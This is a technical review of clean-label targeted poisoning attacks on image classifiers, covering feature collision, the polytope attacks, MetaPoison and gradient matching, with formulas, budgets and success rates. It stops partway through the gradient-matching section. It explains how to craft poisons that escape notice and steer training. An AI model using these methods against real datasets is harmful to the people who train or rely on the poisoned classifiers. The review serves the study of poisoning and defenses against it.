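# Clean-label targeted poisoning of image classifiers: what it costs the attacker and how easily it fails

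## The attack and how its cost is counted

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it reproduces the labels on a large collection of example pictures, the training set. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the classifier, and doing so deliberately is called data poisoning. In clean-label targeted poisoning, the attacker slightly alters a few training pictures so that the trained classifier mislabels one particular picture chosen in advance. Each altered picture still looks normal and keeps its correct label.

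*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the attack with a parrot. The attacker wants a classifier to label one photograph of a parrot, the target image, as "dog". The attacker leaves that photograph unchanged and alters a small share of the dog pictures in the training set, shifting their pixel values by amounts that a person would not notice. The altered pictures are the poisons, and "dog" is the poison class. Anyone who looks through the data still sees dogs labeled "dog". The victim, meaning whoever trains on the data, ends up with a classifier that labels the chosen parrot "dog" but still gets eagles, owls and lovebirds right, so a routine accuracy check does not reveal the attack.

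An attacker can get poisons into a training set without breaking in, by posting them online for a data-collecting bot to find or uploading them to a service that trains on its users' pictures. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues named clean-label attacks in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). They stressed that the attacker needs no influence over the labelling, so an honest expert can label every picture. Working without that influence also makes the attack hard to build, whereas an attacker who controlled the labels could add the parrot photograph itself with the label "dog" and let the classifier memorise it.

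The attacker has to know the target image beforehand. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, note that poisons made for one test picture should not be expected to work on another, even one from the same class. So the plausible attacker is someone who wants one known picture misclassified. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imagine a person who wants a luggage-screening system to pass one particular bag.

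Several better-known attacks resemble this one. Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, lowers the classifier's accuracy on everything, which ordinary testing usually reveals. A backdoor attack teaches the classifier to react to a trigger, such as a small patch, which the attacker must also put on the test picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Evasion alters only the test picture shown to a trained classifier. Targeted poisoning suits an attacker who cannot alter the test picture, for instance because a guard watches the face-recognition camera.

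### The two-level problem

The attacker's task has an exact mathematical form. Number the $N$ training pictures so that the $P$ pictures the attacker may alter come first. Picture $x_i$ has the correct label $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes the attacker makes to its pixels. Write $\ell(x,y;w)$ for the loss, a number that is small when a classifier with weights $w$ gives picture $x$ the label $y$. The target image is $x^t$ (the parrot) and the label the attacker wants for it is $y^{\text{adv}}$ ("dog"). As Geiping and colleagues formulate the problem, here with a single target image, the attacker looks for

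$$\min_{\Delta}\ \ell\big(x^t,\,y^{\text{adv}};\,w_\Delta\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad w=w_\Delta\ \text{minimises}\quad \frac{\ell(x_1+\Delta_1,\,y_1;\,w)+\dots+\ell(x_N+\Delta_N,\,y_N;\,w)}{N},$$

where no entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed a fixed size $\varepsilon$ in either direction, and $\Delta_i=0$ for every picture after the first $P$.

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds weights that fit all the pictures, including the poisons, to their correct labels. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, which is to choose, from all permitted pixel changes, those that make the trained model label the parrot "dog". The problem is hard because the parrot does not appear in the right-hand part, so the pixel changes can affect how it is classified only through the weights.

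To improve a poison by the usual method of small corrective steps, the attacker must know how a small change to one pixel of one dog would affect the parrot's loss. That depends on how the change would alter the final weights, which depend on every update made during training. Researchers have solved this problem directly for simple models, such as support vector machines and logistic regression. Training a deep network takes many updates. Huang and colleagues make 80,000 of them (200 passes over 50,000 pictures in batches of 125), and the attacker would have to differentiate through them all for each small correction to the poisons. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, greatly reduced this computation by running training in reverse. Their method compromised simple models, but according to Huang and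 colleagues it did not work on deep networks.

More computing power would not remove the difficulty, because the attacker does not know which training run to solve for. The victim starts from random weights and shuffles the pictures at random, so the same data can yield many different classifiers. When Huang and colleagues crafted poisons on a single surrogate model (the attacker's stand-in for the victim's network), the poisons fitted that network too closely and failed on freshly initialised ones. Rounding errors also accumulate at each step of the calculation. Practical attacks therefore use approximations. Some simulate only a couple of training updates. Others make the poisons resemble the target image inside a network the attacker already has, or make them push the weights in the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target would. How good an approximation is depends on how the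 victim trains, which is one reason results vary so much between experiments.

### Budget, bound and success rate

Nearly all the experiments use three public collections of labelled pictures.

| Training set | Images | Classes | Images per class | 1% of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | about 1.28 million | 1,000 | about 1,280 | about 12,800 |

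The poison budget is the amount of training data the attacker alters, given as a number of images and as a share of the training set. Altering 500 dog images in CIFAR-10 is a budget of 1%. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) also use a 1% budget, 25 poisons among 2,500 images, to test attacks on fine-tuned models in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. They found that attacks with the same percentage budget can differ in difficulty. If all poisons belong to one class, the budget cannot exceed that class's share of the data, which is 0.5% in TinyImageNet and about 0.1% in ImageNet.

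Most targeted attacks alter images already in the training set, so its size stays the same. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that altering images is easier for the attacker than adding new ones, since every poison also removes a clean example. It is a less realistic model of an outside attacker, who can add images to the web but can hardly edit the ones a victim has already collected.

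The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. With a bound of 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A larger bound lets the attacker change the image more but makes the changes easier to see. Schwarzschild and colleagues fix the bound at 8 in their standardized tests, while Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) use 8, 16 and 22 in *SAGE*, a study of how to clean poisoned data. Xu and colleagues use ε for the poison budget instead.

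Some attacks have no such bound. Shafahi and colleagues penalised the total difference between a poison and the original picture without capping the change to any one pixel, and when Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran the method, one of its cat pictures came out unrecognisable. Whether a poison is clean-label in the full sense therefore depends partly on what people notice. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the picture but not the label. This suggests that looking through the data is a weak safeguard, though the figure pools many attacks and doesn't show how noticeable poisons are under any particular bound.

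The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the target image receives the label the attacker chose. If the attacker wants a parrot labeled "dog" and the classifier labels it "cat", the trial fails. A classifier may also call the parrot a dog without any poisoning, so a matching label doesn't prove that the poisoning worked. Xu and colleagues found that unpoisoned models already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target image and poison class, and they removed these before counting. The proportion is high because they chose half of their target images from those that unpoisoned models often get wrong.

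Each trial requires training a classifier, so samples are small and measured success rates are uncertain. If an attack succeeds in a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $N$ trials, the standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/N}$. For 45 successes in 100 trials, this is $\sqrt{0.45\times0.55/100}\approx0.05$, or 5 percentage points, and a range of two standard errors on each side runs from about 35% to 55%. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting, which would give a standard error of 11 points at the same success rate. In their tests of one attack without a defense, success rose from 75% (15 trials) at a bound of 8 to 95% (19 trials) at a bound of 16, a difference that chance alone could produce.

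Papers also define a trial differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues draw a new target image and poison class at random for each of their 100 trials. Huang and colleagues take ten target images per pair of classes and train six classifiers for each, which gives 60 results from only ten images. If one image is easy to attack, all six of its trials are likely to succeed, so the 60 results are weaker evidence of how the attack would do on a new image than results from 60 different images would be.

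### How the victim trains and what the attacker knows

An image network is a stack of layers. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns that list into a label. The possible lists make up the network's feature space, and two pictures that lie close together in it usually get the same label.

A victim with little data often takes a network that someone else has trained, keeps it unchanged and trains only a new final layer. This is fine-tuning with frozen features, which many papers call transfer learning. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute exactly where the parrot and each poisoned dog lie in feature space, and the victim's training will not move them. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts from a pretrained network but trains all its layers, so the positions shift during training. A victim who trains from scratch starts every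 layer at random values and trains on data that include the poisons, so the attacker has no fixed network to design the poisons against. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" for training that begins from pretrained weights, which is not training from scratch.

Researchers disagree about whether the more realistic danger is to models that retrain only the final layer or to models trained from scratch. Shafahi and colleagues note that retraining only the final layer is common in industry. Huang and colleagues respond that fine-tuning sets tend to be small and well curated, and that an outsider could more realistically add images to the large sets used for training from scratch, which are often scraped from the web. If they are right, poisons are hardest to deliver in the setting where they are easiest to compute.

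A white-box attacker knows the weights of the victim's model, a grey-box attacker knows only its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), and a black-box attacker knows neither. The black-box attacker crafts poisons on a surrogate model and relies on them to work on a different network. If the victim trains from scratch, the final weights don't exist when the poisons are made, so a white-box attack in this sense is possible only if the victim starts from a network that the attacker also has. Papers use these terms differently. Geiping and colleagues describe a grey-box attacker who doesn't know the starting weights, the order of the batches or the data augmentation (the random crops and flips that victims routinely apply to pictures during training). Xu and colleagues call a similar attacker white-box because theirs knows the clean data and the training scheme.

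### Three judgements of the threat

The researchers who built the main attacks regard them as credible threats that require little poisoned data. Shafahi and colleagues report success with a single poisoned image when the victim's feature extractor is frozen. Huang and colleagues report success against networks trained from scratch by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, and often much less. Geiping and colleagues report success by poisoning 0.1% of ImageNet.

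Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the reported success fragile. They found that it depended on choices such as the network, the training recipe and the pair of classes, and that it often fell steeply under ordinary, uniform settings. They are still concerned about some recent methods. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-authored all three attack papers and the benchmark that tests them.

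Xu and colleagues object to reporting a single success rate. In their experiments, under the same budget and bound, the attack succeeded in every trial on some target images and failed in most trials on others, so its cost depends heavily on which image the attacker targets.

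## The case that a handful of images is enough: attacks on fine-tuned models

Researchers who think a handful of poisoned images is enough focus on victims who fine-tune with frozen features, because a fixed feature space removes most of the attacker's difficulty. Shafahi and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the network, since so many victims reuse the same few, such as ResNet and Inception. Fine-tuning sets are also small, so each image has more influence on training. Four attacks published between 2017 and 2021 exploit this setting, using from one to about fifty poisoned images.

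### Altering one training picture

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, came to poisoning from another question. They wanted to know which training examples were responsible for a given prediction. For this they borrowed the influence function from statistics, which estimates how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more or less, without retraining it. The same calculation covers a change to the example's pixels. If the attacker changes picture $x_i$ by $\Delta_i$, the target image's loss on its correct label $y^t$ changes by roughly

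$$-\frac{1}{N}\;\nabla_w \ell(x^t,y^t;w)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\big[\nabla_x\nabla_w\,\ell(x_i,y_i;w)\big]\,\Delta_i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of training pictures and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The bracket and $\Delta_i$ give the change in the pull that picture $x_i$ exerts on the weights. $H^{-1}$ turns the pull into a movement, which is large in directions where the other pictures resist little. The remaining factor turns the movement into a change in the target's loss. An attacker would otherwise have to work back through every training update to get this number. The theory assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which is a fair description of a final layer trained on frozen features.

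Koh and Liang tested the attack on a classifier that told dogs from fish. They took 900 pictures of each from ImageNet, passed them through a frozen Inception v3 network and trained only the top layer. The classifier labelled 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of those 591, they altered one of the 1,800 training pictures in 100 small steps, retraining the top layer after each step. Altering one training picture flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 test pictures, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In a separate test, altering one training picture flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog.

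Koh and Liang kept each altered picture within the rounding of its original 8-bit version, so the two would look identical. Taken literally, this means that saving the poison as an ordinary image file would erase the change. In that case, the experiment is better evidence of how sensitive the classifier was than of what an outsider could deliver through the web. However, Shafahi and colleagues describe the same limit as a perturbation bound of 2, which would survive saving. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to get harder as the training set grows, because it works by making the model overfit in a direction where the data vary little. Although the pixels barely changed, the poison's position in feature space shifted by about as much as a typical picture's distance from the centre of its class, and a defender could look for this shift.

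Extending the method beyond a final layer has proved difficult. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, calls influence-based poisoning highly effective on simple, convex models but an open challenge in deep networks. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, made some progress with a cheaper approximation of $H^{-1}$. They altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and repeated only the last of ten passes through the data. The chosen label became the model's top answer in 37.35% of 2,000 trials, up from 10%. The starting figure was 10% because they tried all ten labels for each of 200 target images, so one trial in ten asked for the label the model already gave. If the model kept its answer in those 200 trials, the attack succeeded in about 30% of the other 1,800. Repeating one pass is still far from training from scratch, and the poisons carried over only weakly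 to a network of another architecture.

### A poison that lands on the target image

Shafahi and colleagues dropped the influence calculation and aimed directly at the target's position in feature space. Their method is called feature collision. The attacker picks an ordinary picture $b$ from the poison class, called the base, and looks for a poison

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(x^t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2 ,$$

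where $f(x)$ is the position of picture $x$ in feature space. The first term pulls the poison toward the target image there. The second keeps it close to the base in pixels, and $\beta$ sets the balance. If the target is a fish and the base is a dog, the result looks like the dog to a person and like the fish to the network.

In each round, the algorithm changes the pixels a little to bring the poison's features closer to the target's, then blends the picture slightly back toward the base. In the dog-and-fish experiment, it stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. That threshold was the smallest distance between any two training pictures.

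A final layer that separates two classes draws a flat boundary through feature space. Without the poison in its training data, the classifier would label the poison a fish, because it lies among the fish in that space. But the poison is labeled "dog", so training rotates the boundary until the poison falls on the dog side. The target image is very close to the poison in feature space, and nothing in training keeps it on the fish side because it is not in the training set, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

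Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and task as Koh and Liang. They trained the final layer from random values on 900 dog pictures, 900 fish pictures and one poison. They repeated this 1,099 times, each time with a different test picture as the target (698 dogs and 401 fish), and the attack always succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Accuracy on the other test pictures, which was 99.5% without the poison, fell by 0.2 points on average and never by more than 0.4. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on long training. A version that limited every pixel change to 2 also succeeded every time.

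The comparison with Koh and Liang's 57% somewhat favors the newer method, because Shafahi and colleagues added an image they chose to the training set, while Koh and Liang altered one already in it. If the pixel limits also differed, one group could alter its image more than the other.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning attacks cannot generally reach 100% success, and they explain why this one did. The final layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit. With more weights than pictures, and no duplicates, some setting of the weights fits every picture, so the trained layer was certain to label the poison "dog". With many more pictures than weights, the best fit might misclassify a single poison, and the target would still be classified correctly.

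They argue that extra classes help the attacker because each one adds 2,048 weights. That seems doubtful, since each class also adds another label that the correct label has to beat for every picture. Their experiment is more persuasive. They added 900 cats, bringing the total to about 2,700 pictures, each described by 2,048 numbers, so a perfect fit was no longer guaranteed. The layer still fitted all the training pictures, and the attack worked on all 100 targets they tried. So the attack doesn't strictly need more weights than pictures, but it does need a victim whose final layer fits even its oddest training examples, and a frozen network that the attacker also has.

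### When the victim trains every layer

Letting the earlier layers train as well defeats a single poison. Shafahi and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with a small version of AlexNet, which they trained first on clean data and then for ten more passes with the poison included. The target was an airplane and the poison class was frog. Before the extra training, the poison and the airplane overlapped in feature space, so the crafting had worked. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the final layer's decision boundary had hardly moved.

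The poison relied on a flaw in the early layers that made a slightly altered frog look like an airplane to the network. When those layers are frozen, training can fit the poison's "frog" label only by moving the decision boundary. When every layer can change, it is easier to correct the flaw, which moves the poison's representation back toward those of other frogs.

To make the poison and the target harder to separate, they blended a faint copy of the target image, which they call a watermark, into each base before the optimisation. At 30% opacity, every pixel moves 30% of the way from the base picture toward the target image. They also used many poisons, each made from a different base, so that the network would have to learn to tell the airplane apart from dozens of different frogs that all contained a trace of it. It failed to do so and instead moved the airplane's features in among those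 of the frogs. The final boundary again turned by only a fraction of a degree, so the attack succeeded through a different mechanism than it does with frozen features.

With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the data, the attack made the network label a chosen bird "dog" in about 60% of 30 trials, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. When the attacker wanted airplanes labelled "frog", the rate was 53% for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% for those the network was least sure of. The attack succeeded less often when the overlay was fainter. In an example with one target, it failed when the researchers left out the overlay, the optimisation or the variety of base pictures.

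Two features of the set-up favoured the attacker. First, the network was small, to keep the many runs short, and labelled only 74.5% of clean test images correctly. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the attack's success partly to the limited ability of a "moderately-sized network" to find features that separate the target from so many poisons, and a larger network might find them. Second, the victim continued training on the same CIFAR-10 images it had started with. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the attacker can change the data only for the last few passes. That would be an unusual kind of access.

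### Is an overlaid picture still clean-label?

The overlay stretches the definition of a clean-label attack. At 30% opacity, a white target pixel over a black base pixel changes the value by about 76 out of 255, more than nine times the bound of 8 that Schwarzschild and colleagues later adopted. The poisons also contain a faint copy of the image the attacker wants misclassified.

Shafahi and colleagues defend the term "clean-label" by arguing that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still write "frog" for a frog with a 30% overlay of the target image. They say that such an overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, though it becomes noticeable at 50%. They admit that frogs overlaid with airplanes don't always look clean, and that dogs overlaid with birds look better. They also assume that the labeller doesn't know the target and doesn't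 see all the poisons side by side.

This is convincing as an argument that the labels are correct, since a frog with a faint airplane over it is still a frog. It is much less convincing as a claim that the poisons would escape notice, because someone who looked through the frog pictures and found 50 with the same faint shape would have good reason to be suspicious.

For larger photographs, Shafahi and colleagues suggest but do not test a less conspicuous disguise, in which the target appears somewhere plausible, such as an airplane flying behind the frog. For example, an attacker who wants a face-recognition system to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photographs that include Alice.

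### Surrounding the target image

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's network. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) set out to remove that requirement, so that poisons posted on the web could work against unknown victims. They found two problems with the obvious approach of crafting poisons that collide with the target in several surrogate models at once. First, each poison has to match the target on hundreds or thousands of feature values in every surrogate, and the optimiser often manages this only by drawing the target into the picture. A poisoned photograph of a hook, for example, acquires a visible fish's tail. Second, a poison that is close to the target in the surrogates' feature spaces may be farther from it in the victim's, where a class boundary can pass between them.

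Their convex polytope attack requires only that the poisons together surround the target in feature space, so no single poison has to resemble it. The convex polytope is the shape the poisons enclose, and a point lies inside it exactly when it is a weighted average of the poisons, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the poisons are ships and the target is a frog. A linear final layer gives each label a score $s(v)=a\cdot v+d$, where $v$ is the picture's list of features and $a$ and $d$ are that label's own weights and constant. The label with the highest score wins. Let $v_1,\dots,v_k$ be the features of the poisons, and let the target's features be $v^t=c_1v_1+\dots+c_kv_k$, with weights $c_j$ of the kind just described. Because the scores are linear and the weights add up to 1,

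$$s_{\text{ship}}(v^t)-s_{\text{frog}}(v^t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\big[s_{\text{ship}}(v_j)-s_{\text{frog}}(v_j)\big].$$

If the layer labels every poison "ship", every bracket on the right is positive, so their weighted average is too. For example, if "ship" scores 2 points higher than "frog" on one poison and 4 points higher on another, it scores 3 points higher at their midpoint. The same holds for every other label, so the layer must also label the target "ship".

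If the target lies outside the polytope, a flat boundary can separate it from all the poisons, so some linear classifier will label the poisons "ship" and the target something else. The attack is therefore guaranteed to succeed exactly when the poisons surround the target, provided the victim's final layer labels them all "ship". Neither condition is certain in a network the attacker has never seen. But a polytope covers more of feature space than the neighbourhood of one point, so the target's features can shift further between networks and still fall inside.

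To craft the poisons, Zhu and colleagues minimise the distance between the target and the nearest weighted average of the poisons, summed over all the surrogates, with separate averaging weights for each surrogate. Each iteration finds the best weights, adjusts the pixels by one step, and clips any change that exceeds the perturbation bound. The algorithm runs for up to 4,000 iterations. At every step, they also randomly switch off some of each surrogate's neurons, a technique called dropout, so that the poisons have to work on many slightly different networks.

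The main test of the convex polytope attack used CIFAR-10. The victim's network had learned from 48,000 images, and the victim then fitted a new final layer to 500 others, 50 from each class. Five of the 50 ships were poisons. In each of 50 trials, the attacker tried to get a different frog labelled "ship". The attacker had 18 surrogate networks built on six architectures. The victims included those six architectures, with different weights, and two the attacker had not used. Convex polytope succeeded in more than 50% of trials against some victims and in close to 50% or more against most. Feature collision, adapted to the same surrogates, never passed 50%.

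The paper's abstract describes poisoning "only 1% of the training set", but the budget of 1% of the fine-tuning set was also 10% of the ships. The perturbation bound was loose too, at 25.5 out of 255, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show an airplane poison from this attack that is extremely noisy. The surrogates had also trained on the same 48,000 images as the victim's network, but Zhu and colleagues report that the attack could still work when the two training sets had no images in common, particularly against larger networks.

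Poisons that surrounded the target only in the final feature space also almost always failed when the victim fine-tuned the network end to end. They never succeeded against a ResNet-50, although the attacker's surrogates included that architecture. Zhu and colleagues then made the poisons surround the target at several depths of the network at once, which raised success above 60% against every victim whose architecture matched a surrogate. Success stayed low against GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates'.

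### Putting the target in the middle

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the convex polytope attack stops improving too early. Once the target is inside the polytope, the quantity the algorithm minimises is zero, so it doesn't move the target further in. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between the surrogates and the victim's network can put it outside again.

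They fixed this by removing the search for weights. Every poison gets the same weight, $1/k$ for $k$ poisons, and the algorithm adjusts the pixels until the average of the poisons' features matches the target's, which puts the target at the centre of the poisons. To check that centring the target mattered, and not just fixing the weights, they tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally did better when the weights were more equal, especially against architectures the attacker had not used.

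The change also made the attack much faster, because the search for weights had taken about 15 of the roughly 17 GPU-hours convex polytope needed per target. With frozen features, 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes on average, compared with 1,002 minutes for convex polytope. A slower version, which averages three random dropout draws per step, took 88 minutes and raised the success rate by 7.44 percentage points on average. Under end-to-end fine-tuning, the same version raised the success rate by 26.75 points and took 98 minutes instead of 1,180.

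Aghakhani and colleagues then varied the number of poisons and the perturbation bound. They used the same frogs and ships as Zhu and colleagues, with 500 fine-tuning images and frozen features, and stopped the attack after 800 rounds to save time. They averaged the success rates over 50 target images and eight victim networks.

| Poisons among 500 images | Perturbation bound (of 255) | Attack success rate |
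|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.5 | 28.0% |
| 5 | 25.5 | 42.5% |
| 7 | 25.5 | 49.5% |
| 10 | 25.5 | 57.8% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 33.0% |
| 5 | 12.8 | 40.4% |
| 5 | 51 | 39.8% |

Adding poisons helped much more than loosening the bound on pixel changes beyond about 13. Aghakhani and colleagues trace most failures to genuine frogs in the fine-tuning set that are close to the target in the victim's feature space and keep it classified correctly. Larger pixel changes don't remove those frogs, but more poisons can outnumber them. The victim had only 50 frogs, which also explains how so few poisons could be enough. Extra poisons added almost no computing time to the bullseye attack, which crafted ten in seven minutes. Convex polytope took 603 minutes and succeeded less often (51.25%).

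The bounds in the table also affect how clean the poisons look. Aghakhani and colleagues concede that their attack adds noticeable noise at the usual bound of 25.5. At a bound of about 8, the distortion was much smaller and the attack still succeeded a third of the time.

The choice of frogs and ships came from Zhu and colleagues, so Aghakhani and colleagues also ran the slower version on all 90 pairs of classes, with five target images per pair. Success averaged 40.83%, not far below the 47.25% they had measured on 50 frogs with "ship" as the poison class. It varied widely with the poison class, from 59 of 360 trials for airplanes to 209 of 360 for trucks. For frogs and ships, the attack succeeded in 35 of 40 trials (87.5%) with the five frogs chosen for this test, almost twice the rate on the full 50, so testing on a few target images can evidently give a very misleading rate.

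Most of these results also assume that the attacker has the victim network's original training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, success fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring the target worked barely better than convex polytope. They consider this a stricter restriction than most threat models impose. The restriction matters less when the victim downloads a well-known network, because the attacker can download it too.

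Bullseye polytope remains a standard attack for testing defences, and Han and colleagues used it alongside feature collision in 2026. Its creators also extended it to several photographs of one object. In the standardized tests of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with frozen features and 25 poisons among 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had the victim's network and 8.5% when the attacker had a different one.

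## The case that under one percent is enough when a model is trained from scratch

Feature collision and the polytope attacks craft poisons to land at particular positions in a network's feature space, but a victim who trains from scratch has no fixed feature space to target. The attacker can make the poisons collide with the parrot in a surrogate network, but the victim's network will have different features. Training can also undo the collision, as it did when Shafahi and colleagues let every layer train.

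An attack on a model trained from scratch therefore has to steer the whole course of training. MetaPoison (Huang et al., 2020) and gradient matching (Geiping et al., 2020) both do this.

### Looking two training steps ahead

Write $T_\Delta(w)$ for the victim's average loss over all training pictures, poisons included, and $A(w)=\ell(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};w)$ for the attacker's loss, which is small when the network calls the parrot a dog. An exact solution would follow every update of the victim's training. Huang and colleagues follow two. Starting from a surrogate's current weights $w$, they compute

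$$w'=w-\alpha\nabla T_\Delta(w),\qquad w''=w'-\alpha\nabla T_\Delta(w'),\qquad \Delta\leftarrow\Delta-\beta\,\nabla_\Delta A(w''),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate (the size of a training step) and $\beta$ is the size of the step in the pixels. The first two formulas are ordinary training on data that include the poisons. The third asks how each poisoned pixel affected the parrot's loss two updates later and changes the pixels to lower that loss. After each round, the algorithm pulls any change that exceeds the limits back inside them.

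Theory partly justifies replacing 80,000 updates with two. Under mild conditions, the error of such a shortened calculation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the first few steps capture most of the signal. Stopping early also limits the rounding errors and the overfitting to one training run that spoil a full calculation. In tests by Huang and colleagues, one look-ahead step gave worse poisons than two, results were about the same from two to nine steps, and twelve did slightly better.

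The poisons must also work at whatever stage of training the victim has reached. So the attacker keeps 24 surrogates, each one pass through the data further along than the last, and averages the parrot's loss over all of them before each change to the poisons. Between rounds, every surrogate trains for one more pass, and any that reaches the last stage restarts from new random weights. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. The evidence for restarting them is weaker, because it raised success from 51% to 60% over 100 victim training runs, a gap not much larger than chance would produce.

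The attack works because the poisons' small effects add up over thousands of training updates. In one test with frogs as poisons and an airplane as the target, the surrogates' average loss on the attacker's label after two updates with the poisons fell from about 9 to about 4 during crafting, then levelled off. A model labels the airplane a frog only when this loss is below zero, so two updates were never enough to change the label. Victims trained to the end on the same poisons did mislabel the airplane. The poisons kept improving after the surrogates' loss had levelled off, so an attacker cannot tell from the crafting run how well the attack will work.

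### MetaPoison's results

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10 with two pairs of classes from earlier work by Shafahi and colleagues. One pair used poisoned dog images to target a bird, and the other used poisoned frog images to target an airplane. They tested ten target images per pair, with six victim models for each image. At a budget of 1%, or 500 images, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair, including 72% for a ResNet20 with poisoned dogs. Poisons made by feature collision failed in every case at every budget.

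Success dropped most steeply between 1% and 0.1% (500 and 50 poisons). Some attacks still succeeded at 0.01%, and a single altered dog image occasionally changed the label a ResNet20 gave, but the networks might have made these isolated mistakes anyway. Results just below 1% are therefore stronger evidence that under one percent is enough.

Several features of the set-up helped the attacker. Huang and colleagues left data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) off by default. Their ResNet20 victims fitted the training set perfectly after about 50 passes but levelled off at about 80% accuracy on new pictures, while the ResNet-18 victims of Geiping and colleagues, trained with augmentation, reached 92%. A network that memorises its training pictures might be more influenced by a few unusual ones. But when Huang and colleagues tested the attack with augmentation on,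 its success rate fell only moderately.

The perturbation bound of 8 also understates how much the poisons changed, because it doesn't count the small colour shift that the attack could apply across a whole picture. The smaller budgets were subsets of one set of 5,000 poisons, made from every dog in CIFAR-10, so a budget of 50 images still meant crafting 5,000. In a separate test, 500 poisons drawn from such a set worked better than 500 crafted by themselves, which helps an attacker who can't be sure which pictures a victim will collect.

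The same poisons can succeed in one training run and fail in the next. Huang and colleagues crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog images to target one bird image, and trained 300 victim models on each set. The six sets performed almost identically, with roughly half of the models classifying the bird as a dog. An attacker in this position can't improve those odds by crafting the poisons again with another random seed.

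How the poisons work inside the network is only partly clear. In a successful attack, the poisoned dogs lay among the birds in the network's early layers and joined the other dogs only at the last convolutional layer, and the target bird moved there with them. MetaPoison isn't explicitly designed to produce this pattern. It resembles what Shafahi and colleagues saw when 50 overlaid frog images moved an airplane into the frog class, but MetaPoison needs no overlay.

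MetaPoison also outperformed the older feature-collision attack in that attack's own setting, where the victim starts from a pretrained network and continues to train all its layers on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues repeated that experiment with the colour shift switched off to make the comparison fair. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images, a budget of 0.05%, whereas feature collision had needed 50 overlaid poisons for about 60%. The attacker had the same network that the victim started from, and with that knowledge a few dozen images seem to be enough even when every layer is trained.

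When a dataset has many classes, a single class may not contain enough images to poison. Huang and colleagues tested spreading the poisons across classes instead. They altered images from all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with each class contributing 1% of the training set, to make the model give a bird a chosen wrong label. They succeeded in 40% to 50% of cases. This shows that poisons from unrelated classes can work together, but it is little evidence about low budgets because the total budget was 10%.

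### Gradient matching

MetaPoison needs a lot of compute because each round of crafting takes the surrogates through their training data again. Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that needed little enough compute to run on ImageNet. They started from one that the clean-label setting forbids, in which the attacker puts the parrot itself into the training set with the label "dog". Every update that used the mislabelled parrot would lower $A$, the attacker's loss, because it would move the weights against the gradient $\nabla A(w)$, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attacker can therefore replace the mislabelled parrot with other pictures whose gradients point the same way.

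Let $G_\Delta(w)$ be the sum of the gradients of the $P$ poisons, each with its correct label:

$$G_\Delta(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_w\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i;\,w).$$

The attacker then minimises

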